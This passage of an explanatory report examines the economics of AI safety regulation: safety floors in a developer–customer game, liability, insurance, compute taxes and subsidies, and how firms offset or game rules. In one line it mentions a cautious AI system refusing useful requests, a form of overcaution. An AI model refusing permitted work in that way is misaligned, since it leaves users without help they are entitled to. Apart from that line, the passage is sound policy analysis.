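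The second theorem is that in every game of this form in which both firms get some of the revenue, the regulator can find a pair of floors, slightly above what the firms were already doing, that leaves both better off. In the example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 require each firm to add another 0.01. That costs a firm 0.0051 and brings it 0.005 in revenue, so it nearly breaks even on its own extra effort. But it also receives 0.005 from the other firm's extra effort, at no cost.

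It is less clear that the commitment has to come from the state. The two companies already have a contract, and they could presumably add a safety standard to it, with damages for falling short. The revised paper accepts part of this argument, describing a simple revenue split as a poor contract for the situation and the floors as a richer kind of contract, but it leaves other private arrangements to future work. Nothing in the game suggests that a regulator can measure safety better than a court can. Antitrust law is an obstacle to such a contract between rival laboratories, so the case for a legally backed commitment may be stronger among competitors, which the paper does not model, than between a developer and its customer.

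### Why a firm might ask for a rule

In the example, each firm would pay up to 0.0625 to have the pair of floors that doubles safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies openly call for regulation. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "the regulation of AI is essential" (Fortune, 2024).

In the same game, the developer also has a self-interested reason to want regulation. It earns 0.25 when both firms have floors but 0.41 when only the specialist has to meet the strict one. If it could write the law, it would put all the duties on its customers. So a developer's appeal for regulation is weak evidence of a shared benefit until it is clear whom the rule would bind. Altman, however, asked for testing before release and some form of licensing for the more capable systems, which would have applied to his own company.

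The specialist's payoff is exactly zero because the model assumes that the split is fixed and that the specialist has no other options. In practice, a company in that position would demand a larger share or leave the business.

### When customers also pay for performance

So far, the firms could improve only safety. In the fuller version of the game, each firm chooses how much to invest in safety and how much in performance, and customers pay for both. Much then depends on how the two interact. Work on safety may make performance more expensive, for instance if a cautious system refuses useful requests, or cheaper, if the same tests reveal both safety and performance faults.

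If there is no interaction, the earlier results still hold. Simulations with equal weight on safety and performance again give a safety level of 0.5 without rules. The developer abruptly cuts its safety work when the specialist's floor reaches a level somewhat below 0.5. The firms' combined profit is again highest with floors of 0.5 and 1.

The revised paper proves that backfiring extends well beyond this case. Some floor on the specialist alone backfires whenever the market would lead both firms to invest in both safety and performance. The proof of mutual gain needs a tighter condition, that the interaction between safety and performance is not too strong in either direction. This interaction is measured by c, which is positive when safety and performance get in each other's way. If all the other cost terms equal 1 and customers value performance twice as much as safety, some floor on the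 specialist backfires whenever c is between −1, the lowest value the game allows, and 0.5. The theorem on mutual gain covers only values between −0.5 and 0.5. When safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward firms for pursuing them together, and a pair of floors may raise safety without making the firms any richer.

The interaction also determines how a floor affects performance. With those cost terms, a firm that only just meets its floor supplies c units less performance for every unit of safety it has to add. If safety and performance conflict and c is 0.3, requiring 0.1 more safety lowers performance by 0.03. If they go together and c is −0.3, the same requirement raises performance by 0.03, so the floor improves both.

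In the original version's simulations, the firms sometimes divided the work. When only the specialist had a floor, the developer worked on performance and left safety entirely to the specialist. When only the developer had a floor and the conflict was strong, the developer handled safety and the specialist worked on performance.

### From a supply chain to a race

The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no data on real companies. Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law and that policymakers cannot use it to choose among audits, taxes and liability. The model's value is in the mechanism it describes, so it matters which assumptions that mechanism needs.

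The game assumes that a unit of safety is the same whoever supplies it, so the specialist can always make up for the developer's neglect, at a price. But Laufer points out in an article that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If the company could not meet the floor without the developer's help, a developer that stopped investing would have no product to share revenue from, so it would have good reason to continue. But if the official test missed the inherited weaknesses, the product could pass while being more dangerous than the game implies. The game also assumes that adaptation never makes a product less safe. According to the revised paper, it can, especially when the developer has published the AI model's trained parameters.

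The model also has only one developer. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist earns 0.04 from a developer that invests nothing in safety, but it could earn 0.1875 on the same terms from a rival that still invested 0.25. A developer that neglected safety would then risk losing its customers, so competition between developers would probably limit the backfiring, though Laufer and colleagues leave this question open. A company that sells its own chatbot directly to the public, as OpenAI does, is both developer and specialist, so it can't leave the safety work to another firm.

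The game also assumes, more importantly for frontier AI, that customers pay for every increase in safety. If they paid nothing for it, the firms would supply none unless a law required it. A floor could not then lower safety, but it would cost both firms money and bring them no benefit. Customers reward safety mainly where they can see the failures, so both theorems fit everyday errors much better than disasters.

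The calculation also leaves out people who neither make nor buy the product. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 1 to them. If the two firms share the work equally, the best final level for everyone together is 2, at which the firms earn nothing. The firms would most like a level of 1, and they would prefer no law to a level above 1.5. So a floor that every firm welcomes can be much lower than the one the public should want.

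The commitment device is the main thing that carries over to a race between rival laboratories. In both settings, a firm may be willing to spend more on safety if it can be sure that another firm will do the same, and a law can provide that assurance. The backfiring mechanism does not carry over so easily. The developer in the game cuts its safety work because the law obliges somebody else to repair the same product. Two laboratories selling separate products do not have to repair each other's, so a weak floor on both gives them no new reason to be careless. The paper therefore does not prove that a weak law on frontier developers is worse than none, and even in the game, a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

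A weak law could still do harm through politics, which the game leaves out. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on an online forum, considers whether a modest law makes people more open to a stronger one or persuades them that the problem is already regulated. It finds the evidence unclear on which effect is larger, or whether there is any effect.

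## Liability, compulsory insurance, taxes and public projects

A legislature that sets a safety floor has to decide how much safety is enough, and in the game between the developer and the specialist, setting the floor slightly wrong could do harm. Liability, taxes and subsidies leave the legislature with less to decide, because each firm chooses how to be safe. American states tried this on a large scale a century ago, when they changed who paid for injuries at work.

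### Workers' compensation

In the early 1900s, an American worker hurt on the job could claim damages only if the employer had been negligent. Even then, the economic historian Price Fishback explains in an encyclopedia article, the employer owed nothing if the worker had known of the danger and accepted it with the job, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the worker's own negligence had contributed to it. Few disputes came to trial, because employers or their insurers usually offered a settlement first.

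State legislatures first altered some of these defences, then replaced the whole system. According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), 43 states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Injured workers received benefits set by law, regardless of who was at fault, and in return gave up the right to sue. These laws put a price on injuries but left factory owners to decide how to guard their machines.

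Employers supported the change even though it came with considerably higher payments to injured workers. In *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930*, Fishback and Kantor (1998) argue that employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Employers expected less uncertainty and lower administrative costs, and they could pass on part of the cost of the benefits by paying lower wages. Workers expected more money after an accident, and even if they were in effect buying it with their wages, the insurance was better than what they had before. Insurers expected to cover more workplaces. The old system had also become harder to predict. In a working paper of the same title, Fishback and Kantor (1996) point to rising accident risk, new employers' liability laws and court decisions that limited employers' defences.

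The same working paper rejects the idea that either employers or workers won the reform at the other side's expense. Workers' compensation is therefore a better example than hockey helmets of a rule that the main parties all wanted, although a worker who would have preferred the higher wage presumably lost a little. The parties still disagreed about the details. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* describes fierce debates in which employers in dangerous industries managed to limit benefits, while organised labour and the commissions that ran the schemes helped to raise them.

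The effect on safety was mixed. The economist James Chelius found that deaths fell in manufacturing after the switch, while a 1987 paper by Fishback found that they rose in coal mining. The results probably differed because different people could prevent the accidents. A factory owner could put guards on the machines, and the switch gave him a stronger reason to do so. A coal miner often worked out of the foreman's sight, was paid by the ton, and decided when to stop loading coal and prop up the roof. Better benefits made an injury less ruinous for him and his family, so he had slightly less reason to stop. The mine owner now paid for more of the accidents but could not easily watch him.

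Liability improves safety most when the party that pays can also prevent the harm. A company that trains an AI model can test it for dangerous abilities, but it has less control over what a customer does with the model. If the company pays for all the harm, the customer may grow careless.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this weakens liability even before an accident happens, because a firm that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has no reason to care how far the damage would exceed its assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

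Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a product that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society and $50 million to the company. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, the company will not take it, and doubling the damages a court could award would not change that decision.

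The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, so for them the problem begins with larger disasters. But much of their value comes from the future profits investors expect. A catastrophe that the public blamed on a company would destroy much of that value just when it was needed to compensate the victims.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless argues that well-designed liability can deter the release of unsafe AGI even when the worst outcome is existential. Before release, a developer cannot reliably estimate how bad a failure would be, and survivable and fatal failures would come from the same fault. Fear of paying for a survivable failure can therefore also stop a release that would have ended in a fatal one. The argument is good if survivable failures are reasonably likely and the developer could afford to pay for them, but much weaker for a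 hazard that seldom does moderate harm.

### A race under well-set liability

Suppose the firms can pay. It may seem natural to charge them for all the harm they cause, but Choi and colleagues show that this can be too much. A firm that releases a safe product usually collects only part of its value, because customers gain something beyond the price they pay. If the firm bears all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit, it will hold back products that society would want. Take the firm's profit from a safe product as the unit. Its incentives then match society's when

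D / L = 1 + C,

where D is the harm to society from an unsafe product, L is the amount the firm has to pay and C is the customers' gain from a safe one.

Suppose a safe product earns its maker 100 and gives customers another 100, while an unsafe one causes 200 of harm. If the firm must decide immediately whether to release the product, without testing it, full liability of 200 makes release unprofitable when the chance that the product is unsafe exceeds one-third. But release benefits society on average as long as that chance is below one-half. Liability of 100 raises the firm's threshold to one-half, because the firm then receives half of the benefit and bears half of the harm.

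Choi and colleagues find that the same condition aligns society's interest with the combined profit of two competing firms, which neither firm tries to maximise. The earlier example of a race, with a market of 100, damages of 100 and a 52 percent chance that the products were unsafe, satisfies the condition if customers gain 100 and the total harm is 200. Society and the two firms together would both do best if the firms waited for the tests. Each firm still releases early, because the loss of 4 from doing so is smaller than the head start of 4.8 that it hopes to gain or fears to concede. The liability makes each firm pay for harm to the public, but not for the market share it takes from its rival.

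Heavier liability could in principle also cancel the head start. In this example, damages of about 111 instead of 100 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. If the first mover kept 90 percent of the later market instead of 60, damages would have to be about 166. To set the right amount, a legislature or court would have to estimate future market shares, and the firms would have to be able to pay the larger sum. Choi and colleagues prefer to shrink the head start, for example with public support for open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They also want universities to have more computing power and data, so that AI systems do not all share the same faults.

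Support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. The analysis assumes that a firm can limit the damage from an unsafe product by withdrawing it after one period, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Insurers as private regulators

The law can deal with judgment-proof firms by making them buy insurance. Suppose the $10 billion company must insure itself for the full $100 billion. An insurer that judges the risk correctly has to charge at least $1 billion a year. If the insurer can see that the company has taken the $300 million precaution, it can lower the premium by $500 million, so the precaution now pays for itself.

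But if the insurer cannot tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves nothing by being careful. Before it had insurance, its own $10 billion was at stake, so the precaution was worth $50 million to it. With insurance, it loses that incentive, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance can therefore leave a firm less careful than it was without any.

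*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers can reduce risk and how they can fail to. They can make customers bear part of each loss, price each customer's risk separately, inspect operations, require particular safety practices and refuse to pay after gross negligence. Some have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. Insurers that cut prices and ask few questions to gain market share are themselves in a race to the bottom, so requiring insurance could move the race from AI developers to their insurers.

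Cristian Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, since competition already discourages many everyday faults. He therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that covers routine risks and proposes a narrow one. A few major developers would have to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the firms it insures. The law would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they cover, because such a company is insuring itself. Trout also thinks the scheme would work best with liability that does not depend on fault, as in workers' compensation, or that falls on one party alone.

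A mutual insurer would have a particular advantage in a race. If one member caused a disaster, the others would help pay for it, so each would have a financial reason to insist that its rivals be careful.

Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to price. Unlike car insurers, which can learn from millions of past accidents, an insurer would have no past cases to draw on. It would have to rely on engineers' judgments about rare events, as a government agency would, and it might not judge any better. Established insurers do not seem eager to offer this coverage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from the liabilities that their corporate policies cover. Trout does not expect the insurer he has in mind to appear without a mandate. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund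 the article. The very worst outcomes might also leave no insurer able to pay claims.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Liability and insurance both require someone to estimate the risk. Guerreiro and his co-authors study what happens when the developer and the regulator sincerely disagree about that estimate. They model a single developer with a new AI product that may harm people who do not use it. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can use what the test revealed to decide whether to release the product fully or withdraw it.

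Suppose each user is worth 5 to the developer. The regulator expects each user to cause harm of 10 to other people, while the developer expects only 1. If the state taxes the developer for harm after it occurs, the developer expects to gain 4 per user and releases the product to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, society loses 5 per user. Even if the tax matches the actual harm, it comes too late to influence a developer who did not expect it. The tax would have worked perfectly if the developer and the regulator had held the same beliefs.

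The state could instead charge the tax in advance, at the regulator's estimate of 10 per user. The developer would then lose 5 on every user, so it would not release the product to everyone for immediate profit. It might still run a trial, because a good result would show that the product was safe and allow a profitable release later. Since the developer is optimistic, it thinks a good result is more likely than the regulator does, so it values the trial more and exposes too many people to the product. To correct this, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers. But only the developer knows what it believes, and it can lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

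Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy with two stages. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it first requires a trial, limited to the number of people at which one more user would add as much expected harm as useful information. After the trial, it either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will therefore include exactly the number of people allowed.

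Testing and approval also still work when firms are judgment-proof, which a version of the model represents by capping taxes at the developer's sales revenue. Under that cap, a tax on actual harm fails in both periods and a tax on expected harm fails in the first. If a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's parameters, there is no second stage, and the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it.

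Some developers already run such trials without being legally required to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release. But a firm that bears only a small part of the harm will choose a larger trial than is best for society.

The result depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, an assumption that a sceptic of regulation would dispute. It makes the optimistic developer wrong by definition, but if the developer is right, the same policy keeps a good product off the market. The paper acknowledges that liability performs well where developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can make firms pay. The case against taxes applies only to taxes at a fixed rate per user. A tax that confiscated all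 the revenue of any developer who exceeded the approved trial would work just as well as the approval system, because it would in effect be the same policy.

The paper's conclusion has also changed. In the 2023 version, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the best outcome. When testing was cheap, they favoured combining compulsory tests with liability, which came close to the best outcome even if firms could not pay for all the harm. A legislature should probably not abolish liability based on the later version. Each tool can also make up for gaps in the other. For example, a developer that knows of a danger the trial missed still has a reason to fix it if it would have to pay for the harm.

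### Taxes on computing power, and subsidies

Taxes have practical advantages over a new licensing agency. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes and that firms already know how to pay them. The revenue could compensate people harmed by AI or pay for inspectors. The US Senate can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, while other bills often need a larger one. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

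A tax must be based on something measurable. Utilities meter electricity and water, so a tax can encourage data centres to use less of both, but there is no comparable measure of the chance of a catastrophe. Under a tax on electricity or computing power, a careful laboratory pays as much as a reckless one of the same size, and both may move their computers abroad. Such a tax can affect safety only indirectly, by changing how firms divide their computing power between safety and performance.

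Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied that indirect effect. In their model, firms buy computing power and spend some of it on performance, which helps them to win the race, and the rest on safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. They describe each firm with two equations:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

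safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here is the odds against a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of spending produces results. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable.

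If a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the firm starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When θ is 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 91.5 percent. When θ is 1.5, it lowers the chance to about 88 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Among identical firms, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. A tax on computing power would therefore improve safety in the first case and reduce it in the second. Nobody can say with much confidence which case applies to frontier AI, because there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

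A small subsidy for a single firm can make a disaster more likely, while an enormous one can make it as unlikely as the government wishes. With a small subsidy, the race continues, and the firms may respond by competing harder on performance. An enormous subsidy leaves the other firms with practically no chance of winning, so the favoured firm can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This works only if the favoured firm cares about winning and not about speed for its own sake. It also effectively creates a monopoly at public expense, and the model leaves out the cost to everyone else.

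The effect of a more moderate subsidy depends on which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues considered a race between two firms, one twice as productive as the other at performance, in which either firm could be given computing power at half price. When the conflict between safety and performance was fairly strong, it was best to help the more productive firm, because its larger lead took some of the pressure off it. When the conflict was very strong, it was best to help neither. When there was little conflict and both firms could cause a disaster, helping the more productive firm did more harm than helping the other, because the less productive firm cut back on safety to keep up.

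In the model, a government should support the more careful company if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. This is not reliably true if the two differ only somewhat in how hard they think safety is. If they differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the less fearful company is often better. A reckless company that falls behind will sacrifice a great deal of safety to catch up, and a careful one will not, so it is more important to keep the reckless one comfortably ahead. This policy would be hard to defend, and it would give every company a reason to look reckless.

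These findings come from solving the model by computer for many chosen values, not from proofs, and the model doesn't let firms leave the race. The findings are better evidence that a plausible subsidy can backfire than of who should receive one. A more promising idea, which Jensen and colleagues leave to later research, is to offer cheap computing power only to firms that commit to a certain level of safety. The government would then have to check that firms kept that commitment, so this subsidy would need much the same inspectors as a mandate.

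### Limits on resources and a cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cap on computing power can reduce safety when only a few firms are racing. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as new capabilities. This would reverse the usual aim of competition authorities and might raise prices for customers.

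In one of these models, the effect of cheaper computing depends on how safety and performance interact, and in the other it depends on how many firms are racing. A government that knew only one of these things could easily choose the wrong policy. In both models, subsidising the whole industry seems risky when many firms are competing and capable systems are hard to make safe.

A state can also enter the race to build AGI. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can sometimes improve the outcome. If the project succeeds, AGI arrives by a safer route. The project can also make private firms more cautious, for the same reason that one company's convincing promise to go slowly can slow its competitors. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

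This depends on the project staying cautious. A government that feared losing to another country might order its own laboratory to hurry, which would add another fast, government-funded competitor to the race. The project would reassure private firms only if they believed this would not happen, so the government needs its own commitment device, such as a law that ties the laboratory's funding to published safety tests.

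A less ambitious public project would fund safety research and give the results to everyone. Trout observes that such research has large upfront costs and that much of its benefit spills over to rivals, so each company has reason to leave it to others. Public funding would solve that problem without adding a competitor. Companies would still be tempted to skip tests that everyone knows how to run, but the research could make those tests cheaper, so a smaller fine would be enough to enforce them.

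## How people and firms adapt to a rule and weaken it

A rule changes one thing people do and leaves them free to adjust the rest. A driver who must wear a seat belt can drive faster, and a landowner who expects a ban on felling trees can cut his down first. Economists call it offsetting behaviour when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk or moving the risk elsewhere. It is easy to imagine such a response to almost any rule, so the useful evidence comes from cases where someone measured the size of the response.

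### Seat belts and riskier driving

The first American car safety regulations, in 1966, required every new vehicle to have seat belts and other protective equipment. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) reported evidence that drivers had taken more risks since then. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the regulations, and the assistant could find no benefit. Other things being equal, there were more accidents, but each tended to do less harm, and the number of drivers killed stayed the same. Peltzman attributed this to people driving less carefully when they feel safer.

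A driver's risk of death is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. If a seat belt makes a crash 45 percent less likely to kill him (the middle of the range that laboratory studies suggested), he would have to crash about 82 percent more often to cancel the benefit. A smaller increase would still leave him safer, but it would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, whom his belt does not protect. Their deaths are therefore a good place to look for evidence of riskier driving.

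In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's theory that people drive less carefully when they are better protected. In 1984 New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed, at different times. This let Cohen and Einav compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not. They also had surveys of belt use in each state. A simple comparison of belt use and deaths would mislead, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav think earlier studies that supported Peltzman made this mistake. They avoided it by using only the differences in belt use that the laws had produced.

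Seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. The laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, but by only about 11 where they could fine a driver only after stopping him for something else.

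People outside cars accounted for only about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 deaths each year, so the test could have missed a small increase in their deaths. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the test with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Laws with stronger enforcement were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars, and most analyses again showed no change for people outside them. But in three of the four versions that gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose after states moved to stronger enforcement, as Peltzman would have predicted.

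Some offset is therefore possible, but evidence from ordinary roads has not supported the claim that it cancels the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the protective effect of the equipment far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he never advised anyone not to wear a belt. He still maintains that every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, because it forbids people to do something without removing their reason for wanting to do it.

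Racing drivers may have offset the entire safety benefit of better cars. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, leaving the number of casualties about the same on average. Racing drivers probably offset more of the benefit than commuters do because taking an extra risk may win them a race, while it saves a commuter only a few minutes. AI companies in a close race are more like racing drivers. If a better safety technique makes each step less dangerous, they may use some of that margin to move faster.

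### Felling trees before the birds arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming it, and federal officials count damage to its habitat as harm. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony on his land. Keeping 200 acres of mature pine could cost him $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. But he could legally fell every tree until the birds moved in, and they seldom nest in pines less than 40 years old. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest way to avoid trouble was the "scorched earth" technique, which meant keeping land in a state that no protected species could occupy.

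In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether landowners behaved this way. They used records of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that surveyors visited in 1984 and again in 1990. For each plot, they counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, since the birds may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They also accounted for the age, type and value of the trees.

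The owner of a 50-year-old stand had a 44 percent chance of felling it during those six years if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 51 percent chance if there were 171. Trees in the areas with the most woodpeckers were also felled about three years younger than trees in areas with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners made large changes. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80. Colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because some plots that close already had woodpeckers and their owners could no longer cut. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

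Lueck and Michael estimate that early felling removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in ideal conditions. Most of the loss was in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, where private land had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from felling their trees, and nobody knows how much forest this saved, so these figures do not prove that the Act backfired.

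The government later weakened the motive for early felling. In 1992 it drafted guidelines that roughly halved the land an owner had to set aside. In 1995 it introduced the Safe Harbor programme, under which an owner who protects an agreed number of birds faces no further restrictions if more arrive. In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), Lueck and Michael found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. The timing is consistent with these policies having reduced it, although other things may have changed as well.

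The woodpecker rule led owners to act early because they could see it coming, could legally act first, and could not easily reverse what they had done. The same conditions held in the spring of 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year. A long public debate over restricting open-weight AI models could similarly prompt developers to publish their models before the law took effect. A legislature can reduce this risk by applying a rule from the day it is announced, but it would then have to settle the details before the public had much chance to comment.

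### Heavier cars and unnecessary waste

Firms can also obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. Japan's fuel economy standards set targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose cars below 1,100 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres per litre of fuel, and cars at or above that weight only 16. A car that weighs 1,080 kilograms and travels 17 kilometres per litre misses its target. If its maker adds 20 kilograms, the car exceeds the lower target, even though it now burns slightly more fuel.

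In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) showed that Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. Unusually many models were just heavy enough to qualify. Without the rule, weights would be spread smoothly, so the size of each cluster indicates how many cars the rule made heavier. In a 2014 working version, Ito and Sallee estimate that 10 percent of cars had gained weight, by 110 kilograms on average, which is about a tenth of a car's weight according to E2e, a research group on energy efficiency. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the additional deaths cost about $1 billion a year.

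The government took weight into account because a single target for all cars would require far more expensive changes to a large car than to a small one. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target when firms had to comply on their own. But a single target worked better if firms that beat it could sell their surplus to firms that missed it. This combination evened out the costs without giving firms a reason to build heavier cars.

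A scheme to reduce greenhouse gases gave some Russian chemical plants a reason to produce more of them. Under Joint Implementation, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project kept out of the atmosphere. It could sell the credit to another country, which could use it instead of cutting its own emissions. The plants earned credits by destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, gives the warming effect of HFC-23 as 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying one tonne of it would bring in about €120,000, much more than destroying it cost, so the plants could make money by producing more waste gas.

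Some plants produced more waste gas so that they could earn carbon credits for destroying it, according to research by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that one plant had produced 2 units of waste sulphur hexafluoride for every 100 units it made for sale. Once it could earn credits, the figure rose to 16.9, without a matching rise in its output of useful products. Schneider estimates that the plants received between 28 and 33 million credits too many. The plants destroyed the extra gas, so the gas itself did no harm, but buyers could use the excess credits to keep emitting, even though the reductions behind those credits had never taken place.

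Better oversight could have prevented this. The projects originally had safeguards against such overproduction, but *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015) reports that the operators of three plants removed them in 2011. Yeo reports that the operators of a fourth plant had never applied them. The host country could approve projects and issue credits without international supervision, and 97 percent of the scheme's credits were issued this way. Russia had little reason to be strict, because its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that it could easily meet its climate target. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had already found the same pattern in a sister scheme for developing countries, where plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

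Paying for destruction was a mistake in itself, because it turned waste into a source of income. If the law had required plants to destroy the gas, each extra tonne would have been an expense. A government that paid AI developers for every dangerous fault they repaired would risk rewarding them for creating more faults, particularly if the developers also decided how many faults counted as normal.

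### Computing power and revenue as thresholds

Several AI laws use size to determine whom to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and such models carry extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26 and reserves many of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Requirements change sharply at each of these thresholds, as they do at the steps in the Japanese standard, but here a firm gains by staying below the threshold.

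A developer could stop training just short of the computing-power threshold. It could also train a very capable model for its own use and sell a smaller one that had learned from it, or spend less computing power on training and more on letting the finished model reason at length. To avoid a revenue threshold, it could put the model in a subsidiary with few sales. The laws address some of these tactics. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies and the computing power used for later rounds of training, and the European Commission can place a model under the stricter rules even if it falls below the threshold.

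There does not yet seem to be good evidence that AI developers have limited their training or sales to avoid a law. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit, and another that suggests some companies did the same to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. A third study, of small firms exempt from the Clean Air Act, found no sign that firms had adjusted their size, although they did move to counties with looser rules.

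A company's incentive to stay below the threshold depends on how close to it the company is. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a year and that a model trained just under the threshold earns 1 percent less than the model the company would otherwise have built. A company expecting $200 million from its model would lose $2 million by staying below, for a net saving of $3 million. A company expecting $20 billion would lose $200 million to save the same $5 million. The largest developers are therefore unlikely to stay below the threshold, while smaller ones close behind them might.

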